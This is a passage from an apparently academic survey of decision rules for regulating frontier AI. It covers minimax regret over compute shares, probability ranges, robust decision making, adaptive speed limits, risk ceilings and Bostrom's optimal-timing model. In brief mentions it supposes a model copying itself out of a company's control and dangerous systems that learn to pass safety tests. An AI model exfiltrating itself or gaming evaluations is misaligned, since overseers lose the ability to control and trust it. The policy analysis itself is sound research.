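*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to the narrower problem of how a frontier laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customer services. In the reference case the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the laboratory goes from an automated programmer to AI better than the top human experts in 18 months. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability that humans permanently lose control of AI if the laboratory keeps these shares. He takes the figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same model to study when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a limit on delay.

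Here a regulator has to fix the shares of computing power before knowing how well safety research works. The division may reduce customers' service over the 18 months by no more than a set amount, 11.5 percent in the main case, and may delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. Gan lists 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as expected, or its lessons partly stop applying to stronger models. In others, extra safety work also speeds up capability research, or the danger continues after the 18 months. He assigns no probabilities to the 13 and searches 11,804 ways of dividing the computing power. The regret of a division under a given technology is its probability of catastrophe minus the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the technology could have achieved.

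If customers can use the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months, the best commitment keeps capability research at 50 percent and raises safety research to 14.5 percent, all at the expense of customers. Some of its results are:

| Technology | Catastrophe in the reference case | Catastrophe under the commitment | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
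| Safety research works as expected | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| The danger continues at full strength afterward | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |

In the ten technologies where safety work doesn't advance capability, committing early causes almost no regret. Regret never exceeds 0.28 points across all the service limits and assumptions about later demand in Gan's main case, and it reaches at most 1.13 when he also varies the model's other parameters. It stays low because the cost and delay of each division don't depend on how productive safety research turns out to be, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions are feasible, and because the divisions' ranking by risk hardly changes from one technology to another.

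Spillover from safety work into capability breaks this pattern. When some safety research also makes models more capable, moving computing power into it takes less service away from customers and delays progress less. An informed regulator would therefore move even more computing power into safety research. A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover can't do that, because the larger share would break the limit on lost services if there were no spillover. The largest regret in the main case is 5.90 points, which occurs in a technology that combines spillover with safety research that benefits from growing computing power. Learning in advance whether spillover exists would reduce it to zero, whereas learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. Regulators therefore have a practical reason to find out how much of a laboratory's safety work also improves its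 models, though Gan assumes that they could learn this perfectly and for free.

Gan warns that a commitment with little regret can still leave a great deal of risk. In the last row of the table, catastrophe is almost certain, but the regret is zero because no permitted division does any better. The model allows a delay of at most 12 months, which is too short to solve the remaining safety problems. If a regulator could choose a longer delay, the same commitment might have a large regret.

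Gan also measures regret in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe, which makes differences look small when that probability is close to 100 percent. Lowering it from 99 to 98 percent counts the same as lowering it from 50 to 49, although the first change doubles humanity's chance of survival. He notes that measuring regret in terms of the underlying hazard could rank the rules differently in the most dangerous technologies. Minimax regret removes the need for odds on how well safety research works, so the 13 technologies have no probabilities attached, but the model still assumes an exact probability of catastrophe within each technology for every division of computing power.

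## Robust choice: probability ranges, speed limits and risk ceilings

Many people in the dispute over AI would rather give a range of probabilities, as Irving once did with 10 to 90 percent, than the exact figures that Gan's model needs. Robust rules suit them because such rules favor a policy that performs acceptably across many probabilities or models over one that is best under a single estimate.

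### The worst expected value in a range

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the best-known rule for choosing with a range of probabilities. The decision maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range and keeps the lowest figure. She then picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. If the probability p of Dangerous lies between a and b, and E(c, p) is the expected value of option c, the rule is to choose the c that solves:

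max over c in C of [ min over p from a to b of E(c, p) ]

On the running table, three ranges lead to three different choices:

| Range for p | Proceed, lowest value | License, lowest value | Pause, lowest value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 percent | 70 | 65 | 40 | Proceed |
| 10 to 50 percent | 50 | 55 | 40 | License |
| 1 to 90 percent | 10 | 35 | 40 | Pause |

The rule is the same as maximizing expected value if the range is a single point, and the same as maximin if the range runs from 0 to 100 percent. People who know something about the odds, but not enough to settle on one number, can therefore use what they know.

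In the table, only the top of the range matters, because Proceed and License both get worse as danger becomes more probable and Pause stays the same. A range of 1 to 50 percent gives the same answer as 49 to 50. The bottom also matters when an option does better in Dangerous than in Safe, like the crash safety program worth 20 in Safe and 90 in Dangerous, because that option's lowest expected value comes at the bottom of the range. With a top of 90 percent, the program beats Pause only if the bottom is above about 29 percent.

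A well-known experiment with urns shows why people might choose this way. One urn holds half red and half blue balls, and another holds both colors in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever color they have to bet on. No single estimate of the unknown urn can explain this, since if it holds less than half red, it holds more than half blue, but a range of estimates can. Someone who chooses this way and thinks the share of red lies between 30 and 70 percent would value a $100 bet on either color at $30 in the unknown urn and at $50 in the known one.

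*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) defends this preference outside the laboratory, though some theorists consider it irrational. Daniel Farber, a law professor, points out that two models with completely different implications are a sign that nobody understands the situation, so the truth may differ from both. The urn, for example, might also contain green balls, or the experimenter might not pay. Officials have similar grounds for wariness when, after months of argument, one forecaster says 0.12 percent and another says 20 percent.

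Officials must still decide which probabilities belong in the range. With Irving's old range, the rule selects Pause, the policy he calls for. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration span 0.12 to 20 percent, and with that range the rule selects Proceed. If a government adds one respected expert who says 90 percent, the choice changes to Pause. Adding an optimist never changes the top of the range, so a company that wants looser rules would have to get the pessimist excluded, and the dispute would then be about who counts as credible.

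The choice also depends on how bad catastrophe is, as it does under expected value. If catastrophe scores −1,000 and its probability range is 0.12 to 20 percent, the rule selects License, because Proceed's lowest expected value falls to −120.

### Allowing for hope as well as fear

Farber calls maximin a blunt tool when precaution is very expensive. He prefers a variant that gives a weight α to the worst expected value in the range and the remaining weight to the best, then picks the option with the highest total. With a probability range of 1 to 90 percent, the scores are 99 − 89α for Proceed, 79.5 − 44.5α for License and 40 for Pause. Proceed scores highest if α is below about 0.44, License if it is between about 0.44 and 0.89, and Pause if it is above about 0.89.

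Farber likes the variant because it depends on three questions that politicians and the public can understand: what the best outcome plausible enough to consider is, what the worst is, and how optimistic or pessimistic we should be in balancing them. Elected officials have to make these judgments openly, whereas technical models tend to hide them.

On the running table, though, choosing α amounts to choosing a probability. With a range of 1 to 90 percent, an α of 0.5 gives the same choice as expected value with p at 45.5 percent, the middle of the range. An official who says she has a degree of pessimism but no probability has still picked a point in that range. She may find pessimism easier to defend in public than a forecast, because it is an attitude and needs no evidence.

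Farber describes another method, named after the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, that assigns weights to the competing estimates. Suppose an official gives 60 percent of the weight to a forecaster who says 1 percent and 40 percent to one who says 90 percent. Simple averaging puts Proceed slightly ahead of License, at 63.4 to 61.7. If she is averse to being wrong about which forecaster to trust, she might take the square root of each expected value before averaging, which penalizes options that do badly under either forecaster. License then scores higher. Farber thinks the method works best when people know all the candidate models and are unsure only which is right. For AI, the weights on the forecasters would be as controversial as the forecasts.

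### Good enough in many futures

All of these methods look for the best option under some formula, whereas satisficing means settling for one that is good enough. Robust satisficing means picking the option that is good enough in the widest set of plausible circumstances. RAND, an American research organization, has developed the main practical version, Robust Decision Making. According to Farber, analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, each describing one possible future. They identify the policies that do well in many of these futures, look for the conditions in which those policies fail, redesign the policies to handle those conditions, and run the model again.

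To apply the method to the running example on a small scale, suppose analysts know neither the probability of Dangerous nor what share of dangers a license's checks miss. They combine six probabilities (10, 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent) with two miss rates for the checks (zero and half), which gives 12 futures. They count an option as good enough in a future if its expected value there is less than 10 points below the best option's.

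| | Good enough when checks miss nothing | Good enough when checks miss half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| License | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| Pause | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 12 |

License fails when danger is improbable, and also when the checks are poor and danger is very probable. The analysts can't do much about the first problem, but they can try to improve the checks. Suppose better testing would make the outcome 2 points worse in every state but cut the missed share from a half to a tenth. The redesigned license is then good enough in 9 of the 12 futures, one more than Proceed. The analysts have found a better policy without having to agree on the odds, which is the main attraction of the exercise.

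However, the count depends on which probabilities the analysts list. If they had chosen six below 20 percent, Proceed would have been good enough in every future and License in none. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raised this worry in their assessment of robust satisficing. They asked whether the rule seems sensible only because people treat the futures as roughly equally probable, which would bring back the probabilities the rule was supposed to avoid. They also asked why anyone should settle for good enough when a rule could pick the best option and still take robustness into account. License falls 15 points short when the probability of danger is 10 percent, and Proceed falls 25 points short when it is 85 percent, but each counts as one failure. The size of the failure seems too important to ignore in a choice about catastrophe.

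Robust Decision Making also needs a model that connects each policy to its results. Flood-defense planners can run models of rivers and rainfall under thousands of assumptions, but nobody has a tested model of how a license or a pause changes the chance of losing control of AI. Analysts could build an untested model and vary every input, but all the runs would share its structure, so they would learn little about the futures it leaves out.

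Little of this work exists for frontier AI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) criticizes developers' safety policies for neglecting it. These policies specify when a company must hold back its own model, but usually include little about what anyone should do after a safeguard fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the application of established risk-management methods to frontier AI remains "comparatively limited", and that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems.

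Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI laboratories, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what they will do if a given scenario occurs, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control without being able to improve itself. A company might have to post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. People can say how they would respond to a scenario even if they disagree about its probability. But a response plan is useful only if someone survives to carry it out, and Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the better investment against existential risk.

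### Speed limits when the company knows more than the regulator

The company being regulated is another source of uncertainty, because its staff learn about a system before officials do and may want to go further than the public would. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result when a regulator can't know what a company will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything.

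Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a fixed fee for taking part and then a hard quota on development, with no extra tax on each step below the quota. Because the company gains more or suffers less from the technology than society does, it is always at least as keen to continue as the regulator. So if bad news makes it stop below the quota, the regulator would want it to stop too. If each step is taxed instead, a company that sees no accidents may grow slightly more confident and continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. A quota limits how far a company can go on such weak evidence. They show that under many such taxes, the worst-case damage has no limit.

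*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also accounts for how people learn about a technology over time. They learn by doing, as developers scale it up, and by waiting, as researchers study what already exists. Acemoglu and Lensman modeled learning by waiting, Gans modeled learning by doing, and Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning may also interact. For example, a side effect of today's system might become visible only after some years, and could then change how people interpret earlier tests.

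In the model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful. In each period the company chooses a level of development, which can never fall. The regulator works out the path she would follow if she controlled the technology herself and uses it as a cap on the company's development. The cap is adaptive because her path depends on what she learns, and it works as a speed limit because it restricts how much the company can add in each period.

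Their first theorem is that this cap gives the best possible guarantee over everything the company might learn and over all the motives in the model. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no policy can do better than the path she would have chosen herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that path does. The cap never does worse than her path. Under it, the company can depart from the path only by going slower, and an over-eager company does that only when it has bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for. In those cases society gains from the delay as well.

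Suppose the cap allows a developer to double its training runs this year, but the developer increases them by only a fifth because it sees signs of a problem in its tests and expects to understand it by next year. The regulator doesn't need to know about the tests. Even though the developer underweights the public's losses, it has found the problem serious enough to slow down.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her policy. A government may announce a strict policy and then prefer another once the technology has advanced, and companies that expect this may act to influence the next policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, only the adaptive speed limit both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to switch to a policy that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Some other policies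 have the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later have reason to replace them. For instance, if a policy charges the company more for stopping short of the limit, the regulator can improve on it by removing that penalty, which makes the company readier to stop early.

The result also holds if the danger can be reduced. In the economists' model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but more slowly if it is more advanced. The cap then also gives safety researchers and lawmakers time to work.

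This is a strong argument for a cap over a tax, but it doesn't settle how tight the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and the regulator uses it to calculate her path. If nobody could learn anything and the only choices were those in the running table, she would pick the option with the highest expected value. At a 20 percent probability of Dangerous she would let development proceed, and at 90 percent she would pause it. Each cap would give the best guarantee against a secretive or greedy company if the probability behind it were right, but neither is robust to that probability being wrong.

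A regulator could calculate the cap from the top of a range of probabilities instead, but their theorems don't cover that case. They also assume that she can enforce the cap perfectly and knows how good or bad each level of the technology would be in each state. For frontier AI, both the odds and the size of the harm are disputed.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

*How to pace the US frontier* lists four ways to slow frontier AI development in the US, in rough order of difficulty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it a week after the employees' letter asking for tools to pace the frontier.

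The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money, but they could stockpile training data, and engineers would continue finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until officials have something better.

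A more lasting option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both, so the group would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the gains with its competitors. Too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of it. The group suggests starting with a 5 percent safety share and raising it if the publication rule works.

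Alternatively, a rule could let companies use only older models to speed up their AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project fears that AI will soon accelerate its own development, and the rule would slow development most if that happens. If AI helps little with research, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful for it as a new one, so the rule would barely slow development. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own progress may therefore accept the rule, which makes it robust to one of the main disagreements in the debate.

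If officials can carry it out well, the group prefers a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk each company poses in the coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company might have to keep its risk below 1 percent a month. It could comply by slowing down, using safer but less efficient methods, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

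The 1 percent monthly ceiling comes from the worked example behind Gan's figures of 18 months of full-speed development and 75 percent risk. Assessors in the example think a ceiling could reduce that risk to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. Three companies, each running a 1 percent risk every month, would reach a combined 40 percent in about 17 months. The group calls the ceiling enormously high and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

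A risk ceiling still requires someone to estimate the probability of catastrophe every month. If one assessor estimates 0.01 percent and another 3 percent, their equally weighted average is about 1.5 percent and the company must change course. If the lower estimate gets 70 percent of the weight, the average is 0.9 percent and the company may continue. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies will pressure the assessors, that a government could use a subjective measure to punish a company it dislikes, and that a monthly test may do little for long-run safety research. The minimum shares and the nine-month rule are cruder, but auditors can check them without forecasting.

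### Whether a regulator can promise both safety and speed

The same proposal also limits delay, because a rival country might overtake the US. In the group's example, a rival would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline on delay. Gan treats the year a rival needs to catch up as a fixed limit and uses the same kind of laboratory as his study of regret.

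In the model, risk comes from running a powerful system, which adds risk each month, and from building a stronger one, which adds risk at each step up. Safety research reduces both. If S is the stock of safety knowledge, each unit of risk is multiplied by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to S halves it. Nobody knows how much knowledge a month of research produces. Gan takes a reference value from the AI Futures Project's example and asks how far below it the true value could be before the two promises conflict.

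Without any safety knowledge, the danger from running the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory must therefore halve it about 5.8 times. If safety research is as productive as the reference value and gets all the computing power, one halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. If research were half as productive, the job would take 34.4 months and the laboratory would run out of time. The break-even point is:

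17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the reference value, no policy can keep both promises. Slowing down, pausing or reordering the work doesn't help, because the laboratory can't learn any faster. The 0.57 threshold is only a minimum requirement, since a laboratory that gave all its computing power to safety for 30 months would never build the final system.

Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the reference value. The laboratory stops advancing its models for a year and puts everything into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development schedule exactly a year late. The available computing power quadruples in that year, so development needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe at 0.69 is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed under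 the reference value. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service and receive nothing until month 30. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's model doesn't show whether any policy could succeed.

Better evidence would reduce the loss from keeping the promise. A regulator who could rule out values below the reference value would need only 7.5 months of safety work before development resumed, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. She has as much reason to fund research on how well safety research works as to fund the safety research itself.

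The lowest productivity she can't rule out determines what she can promise, just as the highest probability in the range determined the choice between Proceed, License and Pause for the official who chooses by the worst expected value. A skeptic about alignment research who says productivity might be 0.3 can block both promises, no matter how many colleagues think it is 1.

A risk ceiling may permit a lot of risk even if everyone obeys it. Gan's version allows three companies a combined 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe a month, and 30 months at that limit would mean a cumulative chance of about 77 percent. The policies he studies do much better only because risk stays below the ceiling most of the time. A budget for total risk would limit the cumulative chance directly.

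### The options under ten assumptions about safety research

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options under ten assumptions about how safety research works, a small stress test in the spirit of Robust Decision Making. He adjusts each option to delay development by up to 12 months and keeps full-speed risk at 75 percent in every case. He adds a version of the pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety. The figures are reductions in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the option raises it.

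| Option | Reference case | Safety research a quarter as productive | Lowest to highest across the ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause, with freed computing power for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 |
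| Only older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | −12.1 to 36.0 |

The ceiling gives both the best and the worst single result in the table, and it raises the probability of catastrophe in four of the ten cases. If safety research is weak, a laboratory must slow down sharply to stay under the ceiling, and it does so only when its systems are already dangerous. The risk each month is then lower but lasts for many more months, so the total can be higher. Minimum shares and the pause with safety research move computing power into safety early, and they reduce risk in every case.

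The robust rules described above mostly lead to the same choice here. A regulator who wants the best worst case would choose the pause with safety research, because it reduces risk by at least 20.8 points. If she wants a reduction of at least 30 points in as many cases as possible, that pause ties with the minimum shares. Both achieve it in nine cases out of ten, while the ceiling does so in four. This is limited evidence against the AI Futures Project's preference for a ceiling, because Gan's laboratory always responds to the ceiling by slowing down and moving the freed computing power to safety. The group favors a ceiling partly because a company could respond in cleverer ways, such as withdrawing a misaligned model.

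The two also differ on when to slow down. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing late, when stronger AI can help with alignment. In Gan's reference case, a 12-month pause with safety research works best at the very start, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. He then assumes that stronger models make safety research three times as productive and that half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to start moves to about the ninth month, but waiting until then only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 27 percent. If only one of the two assumptions holds, waiting has almost no benefit.

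All of these figures rest on invented inputs. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent, the 40 percent, the three companies and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project's example, and he calls them judgments, not estimates. He also calculates the reference productivity from them, by assuming that a 12-month pause would cause the fall from 75 to 40 percent and working out how effective safety research would have to be to produce it. Nobody has measured that effectiveness in a real laboratory.

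Gan found the same minimum productivity, 0.57, when he reran the scenario with full-speed risks of catastrophe of 25, 10 and 5 percent, because he lowers the risk ceiling in proportion to the full-speed risk. A government would probably write a fixed number into law instead. If the ceiling stayed where it is and full-speed risk were only 10 percent, the danger would be about a thirteenth as large. By the same formula, the necessary safety work would take about 6 months instead of 17, and the minimum productivity would be about 0.21. Whether a regulator can promise both a fixed ceiling and a deadline therefore depends on the full-speed probability of catastrophe, which experts dispute.

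## Forgone benefits and dangers other than AI

Gan's model allows only a year of delay because a rival country might catch up. Critics of a pause object that delay would do harm even without rivals. People would go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, economies might stagnate, and a different catastrophe that AI could have averted might strike. If so, a pause has worst cases too, and anyone applying a worst-case rule must include them.

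### When another threat strikes

The running table gives Pause 40 in both states, which leaves out dangers other than AI. Suppose there is a third state in which frontier AI is safe but something else threatens civilization, such as an engineered pandemic. Under Proceed, people have AI advanced enough to limit the damage. Under License, their AI is less advanced and helps less, and under Pause nothing stops the pandemic.

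| | Safe | Dangerous | Other threat | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| License | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now picks License, and Pause does no better than Proceed. If the license's checks can miss a dangerous system, as in the variant where the tests fail, License's worst case also falls to 0, and maximin ranks all three options equally.

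The other rules hardly react. If q is the probability of the other threat, the expected values are:

- Proceed: 100 − 100p − 50q
- License: 80 − 50p − 50q
- Pause: 40 − 40q

Proceed and License still tie at p = 0.4, whatever q is. License and Pause tie at p = 0.8 − 0.2q, so a 1 percent chance of the other threat moves that threshold from 80 to 79.8 percent. The shift favors Pause because License leads Pause by 40 points in Safe but by only 30 when the other threat strikes. License is still the minimax-regret choice, with the same largest regrets of 40, 20 and 60. An official who puts p between 1 and 90 percent and q at no more than 5 percent, and chooses by the worst expected value, still picks Pause, by 38 to 32.5. Only the maximin choice changes, and it would change however unlikely the pandemic was.

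Someone who uses this state to argue against a pause therefore has to show that it is realistic, just as Gardiner required of AI catastrophe. A 0 for Pause is justified only if the threat would end civilization, would arrive during the pause, and would be stopped by more advanced AI but not by ordinary science and existing AI. If dangers other than AI had a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization each year, the chance would be about 0.5 percent over a five-year pause and 9.5 percent over a century-long one. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a halt of a few years.

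More advanced AI could also make other threats worse. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that systems just short of human-level generality could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or help to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall. In that case, Proceed's 50 is too favorable. Bostrom himself concludes instead that nobody should stay at that stage for long, because the stronger AI that comes next might reduce those dangers.

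If an AI takeover and a pandemic that AI could have stopped are both plausible, catastrophe-triggered precaution supports both restricting AI and not restricting it. Sunstein has long objected that strong precaution forbids the steps it requires. The rule of proportion can still help, because a government may prefer the restriction that leaves the smaller danger, but comparing the two dangers requires at least a rough idea of their odds.

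### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's paper is the fullest statement of the case against long delay. He argues that building superintelligence is better compared to a risky operation for severe heart disease than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but she will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

He adopts what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Their average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring rejuvenation medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which implies an average of around 1,400 more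 years. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy compared with never launching when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below about 97 percent. With a smaller gain, from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good as life now.

Because the 97 percent threshold is so high, people can disagree widely about the odds and still accept the first result. With Irving's old range of 10 to 90 percent, launching yields at least 140 expected years, against 40 for never launching. Minimax regret also favors launching, since the maximum regret is 40 years for launching and 1,360 for never launching. Maximin favors never launching, because the worst result is 40 years without a launch and 0 with one.

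Supporters of worst-case rules will say that this comparison assumes its conclusion, because it maximizes an average when nobody has a reliable probability. But Rawls's version of maximin is hard to use here, because it is meant for cases where people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and most people would care about 1,360 extra years of healthy life. Opponents of launching have a stronger argument if they question the 1,400-year figure, or how much a person should value those years.

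Discounting future years is one way to question the value of much longer lives. Suppose people value each successive year 3 percent less than the one before, even if they are sure to be alive for it. A life averaging 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one averaging 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. With a 50 percent risk, Irving would then refuse to launch if his only choices were launching now or never launching.

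### How long to wait for safety

Bostrom's next model allows the launch to be postponed while safety researchers work. Let p₀ be the probability that an immediate launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety progress reduces this probability at a continuous rate r. Before the launch people die at a rate m₀, which is 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁, which is 1/1,400. The launch time that gives existing people the most expected years of life is:

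t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the fraction inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have had a chance at the long life. Waiting is worthwhile while the first effect is larger. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the two effects balance when the risk is about 18.6 percent, so people should wait until it falls that far and then launch. The table gives some of the best waiting times listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

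| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety progress is moderate. They are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

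Under the model, a pause can therefore maximize expected value. Someone who accepts Irving's 50 percent risk estimate and expects safety research to cut the risk by a tenth each year should favor waiting more than nine years, even if she cares only about people now alive and accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about long life. Someone who accepts the lower end of Hinton's range, 10 percent, should favor launching at once.

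Discounting lengthens most of the waits. At 3 percent a year, the wait for an initial risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of only 1 percent, it rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, discounting can shorten the wait instead, since impatient people also want the better life sooner. Bostrom also allows for the possibility that extra years lose value as a life gets longer. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. With discounting, doubled quality of life and a typical health-economics estimate of this effect, the wait in the same 20 percent case is 1.1 years.

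The model greatly overstates the harm of a short delay because it assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year. That rate gives the right average remaining life, but it means that 2.5 percent of humanity dies every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of 8 billion people. Most deaths occur in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the constant rate implies. Using the actual death rate lowers the risk at which people should launch from 18.6 percent to about 6 or 7 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. If it starts at 10 percent, the best wait is several years instead of none. With this correction, Bostrom's own values and method support a fairly long pause instead of haste.

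### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress unevenly. Until superintelligence can be built, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it, restrict it and use its abilities to help them. He expects a "safety windfall" then, with very fast progress for some months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that.

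In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 10 percent a year during the five years before the system exists. It then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent a year for a year, and more slowly later. Five years of work beforehand would cut the risk by 41 percent, and the first 1.3 years with the system in hand would cut it by 48 percent. If the initial risk is 20 percent and nobody can change when the system arrives, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months after it arrives. If people can also speed up development, the best plan is to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The risk at launch is then about 10.5 percent instead of 8.2, but the launch comes four years earlier. In the model, about a tenth of humanity would otherwise die in those four years.

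Bostrom argues that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have AGI and then slowing down before scaling it up and deploying it widely. On this view, now is the wrong time to pause, because a pause of the same length would improve safety more later.

His advice depends on the size of the windfall. Cutting the risk by 70 percent a year is about 11 times as fast as before the system existed. In Gan's milder version, where stronger models only triple the productivity of safety research, a late pause had at best a slight advantage. Nobody has measured either figure. The advice also assumes that developers can stop once they have built the system but before they launch it. Christiano doubts this, and the leading developer may be only a few months ahead. If developers can't stop, those who hurried face the risk of an early launch without the windfall.

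Bostrom also models tests. When the system first exists, the risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a new test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. At the initial values, a single pass would lower the estimated average risk from 50 to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed waiting period does not allow. However, the model does not account for dangerous systems that have learned to pass tests. If a dangerous system passes as easily as a safe one, a pass gives no information about the risk, and following the policy would mean launching too soon.

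The paper lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a useful one later. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive and less safe when it ends. A strong enforcement apparatus could push politics in a totalitarian direction. A recession could make people see the world as a struggle over limited resources. Development might also move to less careful places, and a moratorium meant to be short might never end. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The outcomes are best read as reasons to add columns to the table, each of which needs the same test of realism as the others.

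### Whose lives and whose consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Olle Haggstrom calls the paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Haggstrom also thinks the stated limits of the analysis work as a kind of deniability clause, because Bostrom can present the results and then say that they are not his recommendations. Replying to a similar criticism in a discussion beneath the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue for the person-affecting perspective as the correct one. He regards it as a possible part of a more complicated view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies.

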